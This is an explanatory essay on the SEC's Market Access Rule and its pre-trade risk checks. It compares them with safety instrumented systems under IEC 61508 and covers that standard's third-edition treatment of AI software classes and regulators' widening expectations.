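Paragraph (b) requires a documented system of controls. It largely exempts brokers that forward orders between exchanges to reach better prices under Rule 611, a separate SEC rule, because another broker has just checked those orders, but they must still screen for erroneous orders. Skadden's *A New Era for Equity Market Structure* (2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 611, so the exemption may need rewriting. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) notes that the proposal includes conforming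 amendments to the Market Access Rule.

The first checks in paragraph (c) limit financial exposure. The broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and must reject any order that would exceed them. The SEC requires brokers to count orders toward these thresholds when the orders enter the market. One commenter suggested counting only completed trades, but the SEC thought exposure could build up too fast for that.

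A broker may split a customer's limit between exchanges. In the SEC's example, a customer with a limit of $1,000,000 and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each. The broker may not raise the share at one exchange on the grounds that the customer has left the others unused, so a customer with no other orders still could not place a $250,000 order at one exchange. This split keeps the total within the limit without any communication between the five checks, but it also stops some orders that the full limit would allow.

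The next part of paragraph (c) requires the broker to guard against mistakes by rejecting orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters", whether judged singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit check would treat them alike, but a price check would catch the error.

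The next checks are regulatory and cover legal requirements that can only be met before an order enters the market. For example, a broker must not send an order for a share while trading in it is halted, and must have located shares to borrow before a short sale (a sale of borrowed shares). The software must also block orders in securities that the customer may not trade. The SEC said it meant these checks to enforce existing duties, not to create new ones.

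The last two items in paragraph (c) cover users and completed trades rather than incoming orders. One restricts the trading system to people and accounts the broker has approved. The SEC expects brokers to vet those users, verify their identity and keep the equipment physically secure. The other requires immediate reports of completed trades, so that surveillance staff can see what the customer has bought or sold. The staff need not investigate possible manipulation as quickly.

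Paragraph (d) puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may buy software from an outside firm, which may run it on its own premises and maintain it, but the firm may change a limit only on the broker's specific instruction each time. The firm must also be independent of the customer. Some commenters argued that sophisticated customers build risk software as good as anyone's, but the SEC replied that customers who supplied the software would be policing themselves. Customers may still add tighter limits of their own.

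If a fund's programmers misunderstand how their trading program handles cancelled orders, a risk check they also wrote may contain the same misunderstanding. An independent check is less likely to share the error. Plant engineers separate a trip system from the control system for much the same reason.

An exception lets a broker delegate some regulatory checks to another broker, but not the financial checks. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that broke paragraph (d) by letting an exchange or trading system set the financial thresholds for their orders without the firms' involvement.

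Paragraph (e) requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive or an equivalent officer to certify annually that the controls comply. Commenters asked the SEC to accept a chief risk officer's or an outside firm's signature, but it insisted on the most senior management. The rule does not require anything like a proof test, though FINRA lists testing whether the blocks actually trigger among effective practices. FINRA has also found firms that kept no inventory of the controls and thresholds they had reviewed.

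Under paragraph (f), the SEC may exempt a broker by order if it finds that doing so is in the public interest.

### Stopping a $720 million mistake

The SEC illustrated the danger with a calculation. If an automated program that sends 1,000 orders a second malfunctions and repeats the same order, and nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders. If each order is for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000, the total is $720 million.

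The SEC said that appropriate checks could prevent this outcome but did not say which check would do so or how soon. Both depend on the limits. The limits below are illustrative and are not taken from any rule or firm. Each row assumes that the check works alone and that the market price stays at $20.

| Check | Illustrative limit | First order refused | Time elapsed | Value already sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
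| Size of one order | 10,000 shares | None | – | $720 million after two minutes |
| Price | Within 5% of the current quote | None | – | $720 million after two minutes |
| Duplicates | 20 identical orders in one second | 21st | 0.02 seconds | $120,000 |
| Value over a short period | $10 million in one minute | 1,667th | 1.7 seconds | Just under $10 million |
| Credit | $50 million in total | 8,334th | 8.3 seconds | Just under $50 million |

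Every order in the stream is small and correctly priced, so all 120,000 pass the size and price checks. Only a check that covers several orders together can find the fault. The duplicate check acts fastest, but it searches for identical orders, so it would find nothing if the faulty program changed each order by a few shares. The value check would then have to stop the stream.

How much trading a check prevents also depends on what it does after its first refusal. If the duplicate check refused the 21st order but restarted its count every second, it would let through 20 orders a second for two minutes, or 2,400 orders worth $14.4 million. To stop the stream at $120,000, the check must keep blocking until a person clears it, as a plant's trip system holds its valve closed until a reset. The rule requires the broker to reject orders that exceed the parameters but leaves the check's behaviour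 afterwards to the broker's design.

The credit check can also let through orders worth far more than its limit. Some trading strategies place many orders that never execute, so the SEC allows brokers to count open orders at less than their full value if a reasonable model supports the discount. If the broker's model predicts that 5 per cent of the fund's orders will execute, each open order for $6,000 counts as $300, and all 120,000 together count as $36 million. This is below the $50 million limit, so the check would not act while the orders stayed open. If the price then moved and every order executed, the fund would have bought $720 million of shares.

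The prediction is least reliable when a program malfunctions, because the model describes how the fund normally trades. The SEC tells brokers to monitor and correct such models for accuracy, which helps with gradual changes but not with a fault that lasts two minutes. A broker that uses a discount therefore needs one of the other checks to catch sudden faults.

A check also has to come after the point where the fault arises. If the broker's own order router had generated the 120,000 orders after the credit check, none of the limits in the table would have stopped them. Knight Capital had a failure of this general kind in 2012.

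### "Reasonably designed" and the missing number

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" but sets no threshold in dollars, shares or seconds. The SEC wanted to leave room for differences between firms, since a broker serving small investors needs different limits from one serving high-speed traders. Most commenters who addressed the standard supported it. One objected to the related requirement to fine-tune credit limits "where appropriate", fearing that the SEC could find a broker in breach for not doing so.

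IEC 61508 also leaves each plant to work out the trip point and the safety integrity level (SIL). But once the plant settles on SIL 2, the safety function must fail on fewer than 1 demand in 100, and an assessor can check the calculation before anything goes wrong. The Market Access Rule has no equivalent figure for how often a check may fail to stop a bad order.

Borrowing the SIL scale would not fill this gap. If a broker gave the fund a credit limit of $5 billion, the broker's software could check every order against that limit flawlessly and still pass the whole $720 million stream. The fault would be in the limit, which a SIL doesn't cover, just as it doesn't cover a trip point set too high.

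Judging whether a limit is reasonable requires evidence about the customer. According to the SEC, a broker should examine the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, document its decision and keep checking that the limit still fits. FINRA has found firms whose limits were unreasonable for their business, and others that could not produce documents to support theirs. An examiner can therefore find a bad limit before it causes a loss. But two competent examiners might disagree about whether $50 million or $80 million is reasonable for the same fund, and no calculation could settle it.

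The standard is easier to apply at the extremes. A $5 billion limit for a fund that trades $10 million a day is plainly unreasonable, and so is having no limit. In between, the broker's records matter a great deal, because after an accident an investigator can easily say that the limit was too high.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and the choice of limit

When an order crosses a threshold, the software applies a hard block or a soft block. A hard block rejects the order, and the trader cannot override it. It suits orders that almost nobody would place on purpose, or that the broker could not afford even if the trader meant to place them. A soft block holds the order until somebody reviews it and releases or cancels it, which suits orders that are unusual but often legitimate, such as a pension fund's large sale.

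FINRA includes both hard and soft blocks in its examples of effective practice. It describes hard blocks that keep bond orders from reaching a trading system if the orders would breach a threshold. For soft blocks, which would otherwise be little more than warnings, it recommends written steps for staff to follow, a recorded reason for each release and a separate review by a supervisor.

A broker can also let an order past a hard block by raising the limit. SEC staff say that a broker may change a credit or capital threshold after it has stopped an order, provided that it follows its supervisory procedures and records why. Unlike releasing one order from a soft block, raising a hard limit also affects every later order. If a supervisor raises the fund's limit from $50 million to $80 million for one large trade and forgets to lower it, the next malfunction could send 5,000 more orders of $6,000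 each before the credit check stopped them.

The staff also say that two alternatives to blocking a bad order do not meet the rule. Some systems let the order through and immediately send a cancellation after it ("chase and cancel"), while others scramble the order so that the exchange cannot process it. Both methods allow the order to reach the exchange, where it might execute before the cancellation arrives or cause operational trouble.

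When a broker chooses a limit on order size, it decides which errors to miss and which good orders to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer places 10,000 legitimate orders a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is for more than 50,000 shares and 1 in 100,000 is for more than 200,000. The broker wants to catch orders that are ten times too large because someone typed an extra zero.

A limit of 50,000 shares stops about ten legitimate orders a day and catches an extra zero typed by mistake on any intended order of more than 5,000 shares. A limit of 200,000 stops only one legitimate order every ten days, but it misses an extra zero unless the intended order was for more than 20,000 shares. No limit prevents both kinds of error, because some legitimate orders are as large as some mistaken ones.

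The broker can use both figures, with a soft block at 50,000 shares and a hard block at 200,000. Ordinary large orders are then delayed only briefly, and the hard block rarely stops a legitimate order. But if a mistyped extra zero triggers the soft block once a month, staff will see about 200 legitimate orders for each mistake. Releasing the order will nearly always be correct, and staff may get into the habit of releasing orders without looking. Overrides of this kind contributed to Citigroup's trading error of May 2022.

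Better information can reduce both kinds of error. An order for 50,000 shares is tiny for a stock that trades 50 million shares a day, but it is half the daily volume of one that trades 100,000. FINRA therefore recommends limits that account for each stock's average daily volume and liquidity, as well as market conditions. Knowing the customer also helps with duplicate checks, because some customers deliberately send identical orders in quick succession. After commenters pointed out how hard it is to set these limits, the SEC said that brokers should consider the customer's type, trading patterns and order history.

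A price check depends on the price it uses for comparison, much as a trip system depends on its sensor. If a share closed at $20 and opens at $26 after good news, a check that allows 10 per cent either side of the previous close will reject every sensible order. A check against the last trade avoids this problem but can miss a gradual fall. Suppose a program splits a large sale into 20 small orders, each of which pushes the price down by 2 per cent. With the same 10 per cent limit, the check would accept every order, even though together they would take the price from $20 to about $13.35.

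As a remedy, FINRA suggests keeping the price at the time of the first small order as a fixed benchmark and measuring the cumulative effect against it. It also advises choosing a substitute in advance in case the preferred price is unavailable.

### What an unsent order costs

Software can reach the safe state, "order not sent", at any moment by doing nothing, but the customer may pay for it.

Suppose a dealer buys 100,000 shares from a client at $20 each and tries to hedge, or offset the risk, by selling $2 million of a fund that tends to move with them. The sale would exceed the dealer's credit limit, so the broker's software rejects it as intended, which leaves the dealer with more risk than if the sale had gone through. If the shares fall 3 per cent before staff raise the limit, the dealer loses $60,000, and the hedge would have covered most of that.

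This can happen because a credit check that adds up the value of orders does not measure the customer's overall risk. A sale that reduces a position may use up as much of the limit as one that opens a new position. According to SEC staff, brokers should consider a customer's trading in all markets when they set the limit, but they need only count securities orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems against it. If the dealer hedges with futures contracts, its share purchases use up the limit and the offsetting futures do not restore it.

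Brokers can reduce these costs by warning customers early. The SEC suggests an alert when a customer approaches its threshold, which gives the broker time to consider raising it before a check blocks a hedge. But someone with authority must approve the increase, and the market can move 3 per cent before the broker reaches that person.

Blocking new orders also does not cancel those already sent. In the $720 million example, the credit check blocked the 8,334th order, but the first 8,333 had already reached the exchange. Any that had not yet executed could still do so unless the broker cancelled them separately. The rule's financial checks apply when orders are entered, and they do not require the broker to cancel earlier orders when a later one is blocked.

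## How the remit of safety instrumented systems has changed since 1998

IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in parts between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010, and a third reached its final vote in late 2026. Over those years its method spread across industries, but each safety function still guards against one hazard with a response that engineers fix in advance. The third edition's largest change is to the test a gate applies, because the drafts extend the standard to some software that learns its behaviour from data.

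### One general standard, many industries

Safety functions once ran entirely on hardware, and engineers worried mostly about random part failures. Software shifted their attention to design mistakes, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Several countries wrote their own rules for protective systems before IEC did. HSE issued guidelines on programmable electronics in 1987, German standards sorted protective equipment into eight classes, and a 1996 American standard applied safety integrity levels (SILs) to process plants.

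IEC's general standard is meant to help committees write standards for their own industries and to cover equipment in industries that have none (IEC, 2010). Four industries took up its method as follows.

| Industry | Standard | First edition | Latest edition | Typical function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | IEC 61511 | 2003 | 2016 | Close the inlet when pressure passes a limit |
| Machinery | IEC 62061 | 2005 | 2021 | Cut power to the motor when a guard opens |
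| Nuclear power | IEC 61513 | 2001 | 2026 | Shut down the reactor when the neutron level passes a limit |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | 2011 | 2018 | Limit engine power when the accelerator's two sensors disagree |

Each industry adapted the method to its own needs. The car standard replaces the four SILs with grades A to D, which depend on how badly someone could be hurt, how often the car is in the relevant situation and whether the driver could still control it. The nuclear standard ranks functions by their importance to safety, and its new edition (IEC, 2026) applies to upgrades of existing plants as well as to new ones. The machinery standard covered only electrical and electronic control systems until IEC (2021) extended it to other technologies, such as hydraulics and pneumatics. ISO presents its car standard as an adaptation of IEC 61508, and Codethink, a British software company, calls IEC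 61508 the foundation of many such standards.

The general standard still has a wide reach. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 of the third edition, lists 21 committees and subcommittees with an interest in it, including those for railways, household appliances and medical equipment.

The remit of an individual safety function has not widened since 1998. IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event", and the first edition used the same phrase. Slides from NTNU (2024) describe each function in a process plant as solving one task in response to a demand. A refinery with 200 functions has a separate hazard, trip point and response on file for each, so the method has spread by adding more functions of the same narrow scope.

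The draft of Part 1 extends the method beyond gates by covering control systems as well as protection systems. In a car, the same equipment often does both jobs. An electronic braking system can have a safety grade even though it doesn't block anyone's action.

### What the third edition changes

The table compares the remit of a safety function under the first two editions with its remit under the third-edition drafts.

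| Question | First and second editions | Third-edition drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there | No change listed |
| Hazards | One specific hazardous event for each function | No change listed, but the analysis must take account of human factors |
| Coverage | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | No change listed |
| Test | Set by the specification, with no route for machine learning | Admits some AI software, partly on extra conditions |
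| Control | The owner, subject to change procedures and independent assessment | The same, with more rules on who may check the work |

Most of the revision concerns the people and methods behind safety systems. A new annex to Part 1 sets minimum levels of independence for those who verify, validate, audit and assess a safety system. The later list of changes in IEC's register entry for Part 1 also includes more detailed requirements on competence. According to IEC (2026), Part 2, which covers hardware, adds requirements on self-diagnosis and common causes of failure. For Part 5, which describes ways of choosing a SIL, IEC lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts.

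The standard still leaves the choice of SIL to its users, and it still bars a single system in low-demand use from claiming a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.00001, however reliable its components are calculated to be. A company that needs more protection must add another layer, so a plant's safety cannot rest entirely on the calculated reliability of one system.

The 2010 edition remains in force until IEC publishes the new one. IEC circulated the draft for comment and voting from 14 February to 9 May 2025. It registered the final text of Part 3, on software, on 1 June 2026, and its register lists 13 November 2026 as the close of the last vote on Parts 1, 2 and 5. In that vote, national committees can approve or reject the text but cannot change it. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, which fits these dates, although its page still lists the 2025 draft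 as due in early 2026.

The process-plant standard also has a 2026 issue, but it contains no new text and did not change the rules. IEC's catalogue lists it as a pack dated 13 February 2026 that contains the 2016 requirements with their 2017 amendment, the 2016 guidance, and two technical reports from 2018 and 2020. The 2024 pack had the same contents.

### Software that learns its test

The second edition of IEC 61508 barely mentions artificial intelligence. Its software part recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and some other safety standards forbid AI. The third-edition drafts sort software into three technology classes taken from ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 report on AI and functional safety. ISO and IEC's joint AI committee wrote that report in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508 (Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*).

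Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of the report, sets out the classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the software under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

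One product can contain components of different classes. The code libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary software and can belong to class I. The trained network that runs on them is more likely to be class II or III.

The report also classifies uses of AI by how directly the AI is involved in the safety function. Suppose a plant adds AI to the pressure vessel described earlier. If a trained model decides when to close the inlet valve, it makes an automated decision inside the safety system, which is the most demanding use. If the model only looks for signs that the transmitter is drifting, it is still inside the system but does not decide when to close the valve. Engineers might also use a model to help design the safety function and then leave it out of the finished system.

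A model that runs the ordinary process can affect the safety function without being part of it. If it pushes the vessel closer to its limit and doubles the frequency of overpressure, the trip system needs half the probability of failure on demand to meet the same target, even though nobody has changed the trip system. The report treats this indirect effect as a separate level of use. AI falls under the existing approach regardless of its class only if it cannot affect the safety function, for example because it is sandboxed.

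For every use except that isolated one, the classification table allows learning only during development. A model that kept learning in service would move away from the behaviour its engineers had tested. A bounded remit also requires that the gate's own operation cannot change its test. A frozen model meets that condition because it does not update itself from each trip.

A frozen model can still be hard to describe. The owner of an ordinary trip system can write "close at 2.6 bar" in the specification, and a technician can check it. A network with thousands of parameters also applies a fixed test, but often nobody can write down which pressures, temperatures and flows would cause a trip. The report describes this problem when it says machine learning is driven less by specification and more by data. The remit is still bounded under the strict definition, but an inspector would have much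 more trouble checking the boundary.

The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I software, and to class II in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that the AI committee is still writing. It does not list class III. The same clause appears on the British standards body BSI's consultation page, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. BSI's page for the software part is less clear, because it applies the standard to class I and then mentions classes II and III without specifying whether they are covered. Until the final text settles this, Part 1 is the better guide, since class III is by definition software for which nobody has adequate methods.

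A note in Part 1 could mislead buyers because it allows the SIL concept to apply to hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 processor running a model that the standard doesn't cover. The rating would describe how rarely the processor fails, but not whether the model recognises a dangerous vessel.

The condition on class II also depends on TS 22440 being ready. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. The third part, with worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 appears first, it will refer engineers who want to use class II software to an unfinished document.

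TS 22440 also covers conventional safety functions that guard systems using AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German project entry, lists this case alongside AI inside the safety function and AI as a design tool. BSI's proposal for the series also covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

Egawa and Mariani describe three designs from the 2024 report for making AI components safer. In the first, a detector switches from the AI component to a simple back-up, which may be to do nothing, when conditions become unsafe. In the second, a supervisor restricts the AI to a safe subset of its actions. The third is for cases where engineers know neither a safe back-up nor safe limits. They can run several AI components and combine their outputs by voting. The components should preferably be built by different teams with different training data so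 that they don't share the same mistake.

The first two designs keep most of what makes an interlock easy to bound, though the second loses some of this if the supervisor works out the safe subset while the system is running, as the design permits. For example, a supervisor that always limits a robot arm to 0.5 metres a second applies a fixed test. If it instead calculates a new limit every second from its estimate of who is nearby, it still follows a rule that engineers fixed in advance, but the result depends on how well it detects people. Voting between AI components does not restore a written threshold either, since three models may all be wrong about the same unfamiliar case.

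The car industry is writing its own standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026) had reached only the preliminary stage in March 2026. It would cover safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so sector standards may divide up the subject as they did after 1998.

### People and attackers

The drafts treat human error and deliberate attack as matters for the hazard analysis and leave most of the detailed requirements for both to other documents.

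The draft of Part 1 requires engineers to consider people's influence on safety, and IEC's draft of Part 4 defines "human factors" and "human error". Part 1 also notes that a person can form part of a safety system, but it does not consider human-factor design requirements in detail. If a group finds that an operator might close the wrong outlet valve, it can record the mistake as a cause of overpressure and specify a trip that responds to the overpressure without supervising the operator.

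The second edition already required engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised action in the hazard analysis. The 2025 draft keeps that requirement and still leaves precautions against intruders to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security.

The 2025 draft adds that, where a security assessment finds a foreseeable risk, it is "essential that measures be taken" throughout the life cycle. The scope in IEC's later register entry does not include that sentence, but the entry is a summary, and the standard may still contain it.

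The 2016 revision of IEC 61511 required plants to assess the security risks to their safety instrumented systems and to design the systems to withstand those risks. The 2021 machinery standard leaves specific security measures to a separate technical report.

This division keeps each safety function's list of hazards short. A pressure trip that also had to judge whether a command came from an intruder would need new inputs and a much less definite test. Security threats also change faster than a standard whose second and third editions are about 16 years apart. The disadvantage is that the safety engineer may assume the security team has protected the trip system, while the security team may assume the trip system's separation from the control system is protection enough. The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers showed that someone had to take responsibility for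 the connection between safety and security.

### More functions, higher grades and shared equipment

Even under a stable definition, the role of safety instrumented systems can grow within a plant. An owner can install more safety functions than the hazards require, or assign a higher SIL than the risk justifies, without violating the standard.

Safety engineers commonly complain that plants specify a higher SIL than they need. There appears to be no public census of safety functions that records the SIL each one has and the SIL it needs, so the complaint rests on professional opinion. The overpressure calculation shows how it could happen. The function needed a PFD of 0.01 because the group assumed one overpressure a decade and a relief valve that fails 1 time in 100. Suppose the group had been cautious and set both figures three times too high. The true frequency of overpressure past the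 relief valve would then be 0.1/3 × 0.01/3, or about 0.00011 a year, and a PFD of 0.09 would meet the target of 0.00001 a year. The plant would have specified SIL 2 for a function that needed only SIL 1.

Analysts have an incentive to overestimate hazards, because they may have to explain an underestimate after an accident but are unlikely to hear about an overestimate. HSE's requirement for a direct link between a safety system and a hazard discourages safety functions that address no hazard, but it does less to discourage setting a SIL one level too high.

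A higher safety integrity level (SIL) doesn't give a safety function new powers or make it cover more hazards. A valve, for example, still closes at the same pressure. But unnecessary closures may become more frequent, because a stricter target can lead designers to add a second valve.

The equipment has also changed. Traditionally, a trip system had its own controllers, wiring and engineering software. Siemens' *Process Safety Systems*, an undated product page, advertises a network that carries ordinary and safety messages over the same cable. Each safety message has a number, a checksum and a time limit for its arrival, so the receiving device can detect a lost, late or corrupted message and go to its safe state.

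The page is marketing, so it is evidence that such products exist but not of how many plants use them. A shared network does not change a function's hazard, test or action, but it can change who controls the function in practice, because more people and computers have a connection that might reach the safety controller. Checksums are good at detecting accidental corruption but do not stop an intruder who has legitimate access to the engineering software.

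Shared programmable equipment also makes it easier to add functions. A new trip on a relay system needed new wiring and a new relay. On a controller with spare capacity, engineers may need only to connect a sensor and a valve and change the configuration. If the sensor and valve are already there, the new function can cost little to install, with the expense coming later from testing and false stops.

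### The price of an extra function

Testing is one of those expenses. At the 61508 Association's failure rates, a simple overpressure function needs a proof test about every ten months to reach a PFD of 0.01. If the true requirement were 0.09, the same formula would allow nearly eight years between tests. A sensible plant would not leave a valve that long, but the comparison shows how much work an unnecessary SIL can create. A site with 100 functions tested yearly does about two tests a week, and each may need a bypass that leaves the plant less protected while it lasts.

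A plant loses more production to false stops as it adds safety functions. The Association puts the safe failure rate of a valve assembly at 3.9 per million hours, or about 0.034 a year. A plant with 100 functions and one valve in each would therefore have about 3.4 such failures a year. If each one stopped the whole plant for a day, the plant would lose nearly 1 per cent of its annual production, before counting false trips from sensors. Many would stop only one unit, so this is an upper estimate for valves alone, but it gives managers a reason to question each new function.

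IEC 61508 does not cover a function when one system can meet the tolerable risk alone and needs less reliability than SIL 1. A plant can therefore leave minor protective actions in its ordinary control system without going through the standard's life cycle of specification, testing and assessment. This keeps the safety system small when the hazard is minor, but it also gives companies a financial reason to classify a serious hazard as minor and under-specify the protection against it.

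The failure rates in these calculations come from recorded faults, and the numbers of tests and stops follow by arithmetic. How much those tests and stops influence the number of functions a plant installs is a matter of judgement, because the evidence would be in companies' own records of functions they rejected or removed.

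## How the remit of pre-trade checks has changed since 2010

The SEC has not amended the text of the Market Access Rule since adopting it in November 2010. But regulators expect a broker's checks to cover more in 2026 than they did then, partly because the rule takes some of its requirements from other laws and partly because officials have spelled out more of what they want. The checks' formal power is still to refuse an order.

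### The dispute over whose orders to cover

The SEC received 47 comment letters on its January 2010 proposal. Nearly all supported its aim, but some commenters thought the rule should cover only unfiltered access, the practice that had prompted it. According to the SEC, one warned of duplicative and costly regulation, and another agreed that unfiltered access was dangerous but questioned the need to cover anything else.

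Other commenters wanted the same standard for everybody. One argued that a rule covering only customers' orders would give a broker's own trading an advantage over its customers' business.

The SEC applied the rule to all market access, including brokers' own trading and traditional business for clients, because it thought the same risks arose whenever a broker traded as a member of an exchange. A broker's own trading program can malfunction just as a hedge fund's can. The SEC also expected the wider rule to cost careful firms little, since many of them already ran such checks.

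The rule therefore covered much more than the unfiltered access that prompted it. The highest estimate the SEC cited put unfiltered access at 38 per cent of volume, so a rule limited to such access would have left out more than three fifths of trading. It would also have left out Knight Capital, whose 2012 losses came from its own order router.

WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty*, a law firm's summary of the final rule, lists four changes that the SEC made between proposal and adoption. They altered three of the five answers that describe a gate's remit:

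- **Coverage grew** to include alternative trading systems that admit customers who are not brokers. Nobody who commented wanted to leave those orders unchecked. Six commenters wanted the system's operator to run the checks, while others suggested the broker that settles the trades or proposed applying the rule to the customers themselves.
- **Coverage shrank** for brokers that forward orders between exchanges under Rule 611. The SEC kept this exception narrow. A broker that forwards an order because a customer asked for a particular exchange must run the full set of checks.
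- **Control loosened** slightly, because a broker could now delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that was itself a broker.
- **The test loosened** too, because the SEC let brokers discount open orders that were unlikely to execute.

The discount, under which a $6,000 order might count as $300, appears only in the SEC's commentary and not in the rule's paragraph on financial checks, which the SEC adopted exactly as proposed. The SEC therefore began interpreting the rule on the day it adopted it.

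### A definition that changes with other laws

The rule requires checks that enforce "regulatory requirements", defined as all federal securities laws and rules, and all exchange and FINRA rules, "that are applicable in connection with market access". Two commenters asked the SEC to confirm that this definition did not expand brokers' duties. The SEC replied that the definition referred to existing duties and was not meant to expand them, but that its content "would, of course, adjust over time" as laws changed.

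Both statements can be true because they describe different times. At adoption, the definition covered only duties that brokers already had. Any later rule about entering orders could add to what a broker's software had to check.

Under the federal Market Access Rule, a change to an exchange's own rules can require every broker with access to that exchange to add a pre-trade check. Suppose an exchange decides to accept a certain type of order only before 3.50 pm. Before 2010, a broker that sent one at 3.55 pm would have broken the exchange's rule. Now the broker also needs a system reasonably designed to stop the order before it is sent, and its chief executive must certify each year that its controls comply with the federal rule.

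The SEC accepted part of this point in 2010, saying the rule created a clear duty to have mechanisms that would enforce the old requirements in fast, automated markets. A broker that had relied on staff to remember a requirement now had to build a check to enforce it.

The definition includes only requirements connected with having or providing access to a market, so a new rule on how brokers advertise would not count. Of these, only requirements that a broker must meet before it enters an order become blocks, which leaves out duties such as watching for fraud.

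FINRA examiners have begun to judge brokers' price checks partly against a rule that did not exist in 2010, the price bands known as Limit Up-Limit Down. The SEC approved the bands in 2012, after the Market Access Rule was in force, to stop a share from trading too far from its recent average price. In its 2025 oversight report, FINRA faulted firms that did not consider these bands when they set limits for catching mistaken orders.

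Exchanges must file rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment, so nobody can add to the list of checks in secret. But each filing deals with one change, and there is no regular review of how many conditions an order must satisfy in total. A new trip function in a chemical plant normally starts with a study of that plant's hazards, whereas a broker may need to add a check because of a decision made elsewhere by people who were not considering its software.

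The remit of pre-trade checks is still bounded, because the grounds on which a program can reject an order don't expand as it rejects more of them. But Congress, the SEC, FINRA and each exchange can all add to the list of hazards.

### The staff's answers of 2014

In April 2014 the SEC's staff published answers to common questions about the rule. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, much of this guidance came from the rule's text or the SEC's 2010 release, but some answers changed the remit of the checks.

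In one answer, the SEC staff treated a market maker's quotes as orders. The rule does not define "order", so the staff used the definition in Regulation ATS, the SEC's 1998 rules for alternative trading systems. That definition covers any firm indication of willingness to buy or sell, including a quotation. Although the definition already existed, applying it settled an open question in favour of wider coverage. A market maker that had left its quotes out of its checks would have had to add them.

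In 2010, the SEC required the parts of a divided credit limit to add up to no more than the whole. In another answer in 2014, its staff extended this condition to a broker's checks in general, saying that a broker with several stand-alone systems would have to coordinate them to meet both financial and regulatory requirements.

The staff also read some requirements narrowly. The SEC's release had said that effective financial controls must be automated, but the staff accepted manual checks for orders handled by hand from start to finish. Where the customer is a broker with customers of its own, the staff applied the credit threshold to that broker and not to each of its customers.

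### What FINRA's examiners look for

FINRA's annual oversight reports describe deficiencies its examiners found and practices they thought effective. Between the 2022 and 2025 reports, the market access section went from three headings for deficiencies to seven, and from five headings for effective practices to nine. The 2026 report kept the 2025 headings and changed some of the details.

Longer reports do not necessarily mean more duties for brokers. The table tracks six items across the three reports and gives the nearest basis for each in the 2010 rule or the SEC's release.

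| Item | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 | Basis in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other fixed income | Deficiency | Deficiency | Deficiency | The release lists debt securities |
| Order types left out of price checks | Not mentioned | Deficiency, with limit-on-close orders as the example | Deficiency, with market maker peg orders added | The rule has no exception by order type |
| Messages added up across connections | Not mentioned | Deficiency | Deficiency | The release mentions operational risks in general |
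| Market impact | Effective practice for market orders | Wider effective practice, plus a deficiency for ignoring liquidity | As in 2025 | The rule mentions limits "over a short period of time" |
| All trading sessions | Not mentioned | Effective practice | Effective practice | The rule has no exception by time of day |
| Surveillance for manipulation | Effective practice | Deficiency | Deficiency | The release lists it as an existing duty |

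The rule has covered fixed income from the start, but in June 2011 the SEC postponed it for bonds, along with the credit and capital limits for all securities, until 30 November of that year. By 2022, FINRA was reporting that some firms had no order limits or checks for duplicate orders on trading systems that handled bonds.

FINRA's 2022 and 2025 reports also criticised firms that let an alternative trading system set the financial limits for their bond orders. The 2026 report extended the criticism to exchanges and dropped the reference to bonds. The broader criticism matches the scope of paragraph (d), which had always applied to every kind of security and every venue.

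The findings on order types also restate an old duty, since they call for firms to restore price controls that have weakened. The 2010 rule exempts no order type, including the one added in 2026, the market maker peg order, whose price the exchange's system keeps adjusting as the market moves. The advice to apply controls in all trading sessions also restates an old duty, because the rule applies at whatever hour an order goes to an exchange.

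The SEC's release had already named monitoring for manipulation among brokers' post-trade duties. FINRA moved it from a list of good ideas in 2022 to a list of failures by 2025, which looks more like growth in the remit. But stricter enforcement of a monitoring duty does not give the gate any new ground for blocking an order.

The item on messages is the best evidence of a wider remit. FINRA criticized firms that rely on separate control systems, and gave the example of one customer sending excessive messages across different ports (connections to an exchange) and venues. A customer with ten connections, each limited to 1,000 messages a second, could send 10,000 a second without triggering any of the ten checks. If most of the messages are small, correctly priced orders that the customer soon cancels, the broker may have little money at risk and there may be no error in any single order.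 But the volume could slow an exchange's systems or hide a fault in the customer's program.

The financial paragraph of the 2010 rule does not name that hazard. A regulator can still apply the rule to messages through the general duty to manage "other risks", the words "over a short period of time", or the staff's 2014 answers on excessive quotes and coordination. Each of these interpretations is reasonable, but they have modestly shifted the remit. A broker that read only the list of financial checks in 2010 might not have built a counter that adds up messages across all its connections.

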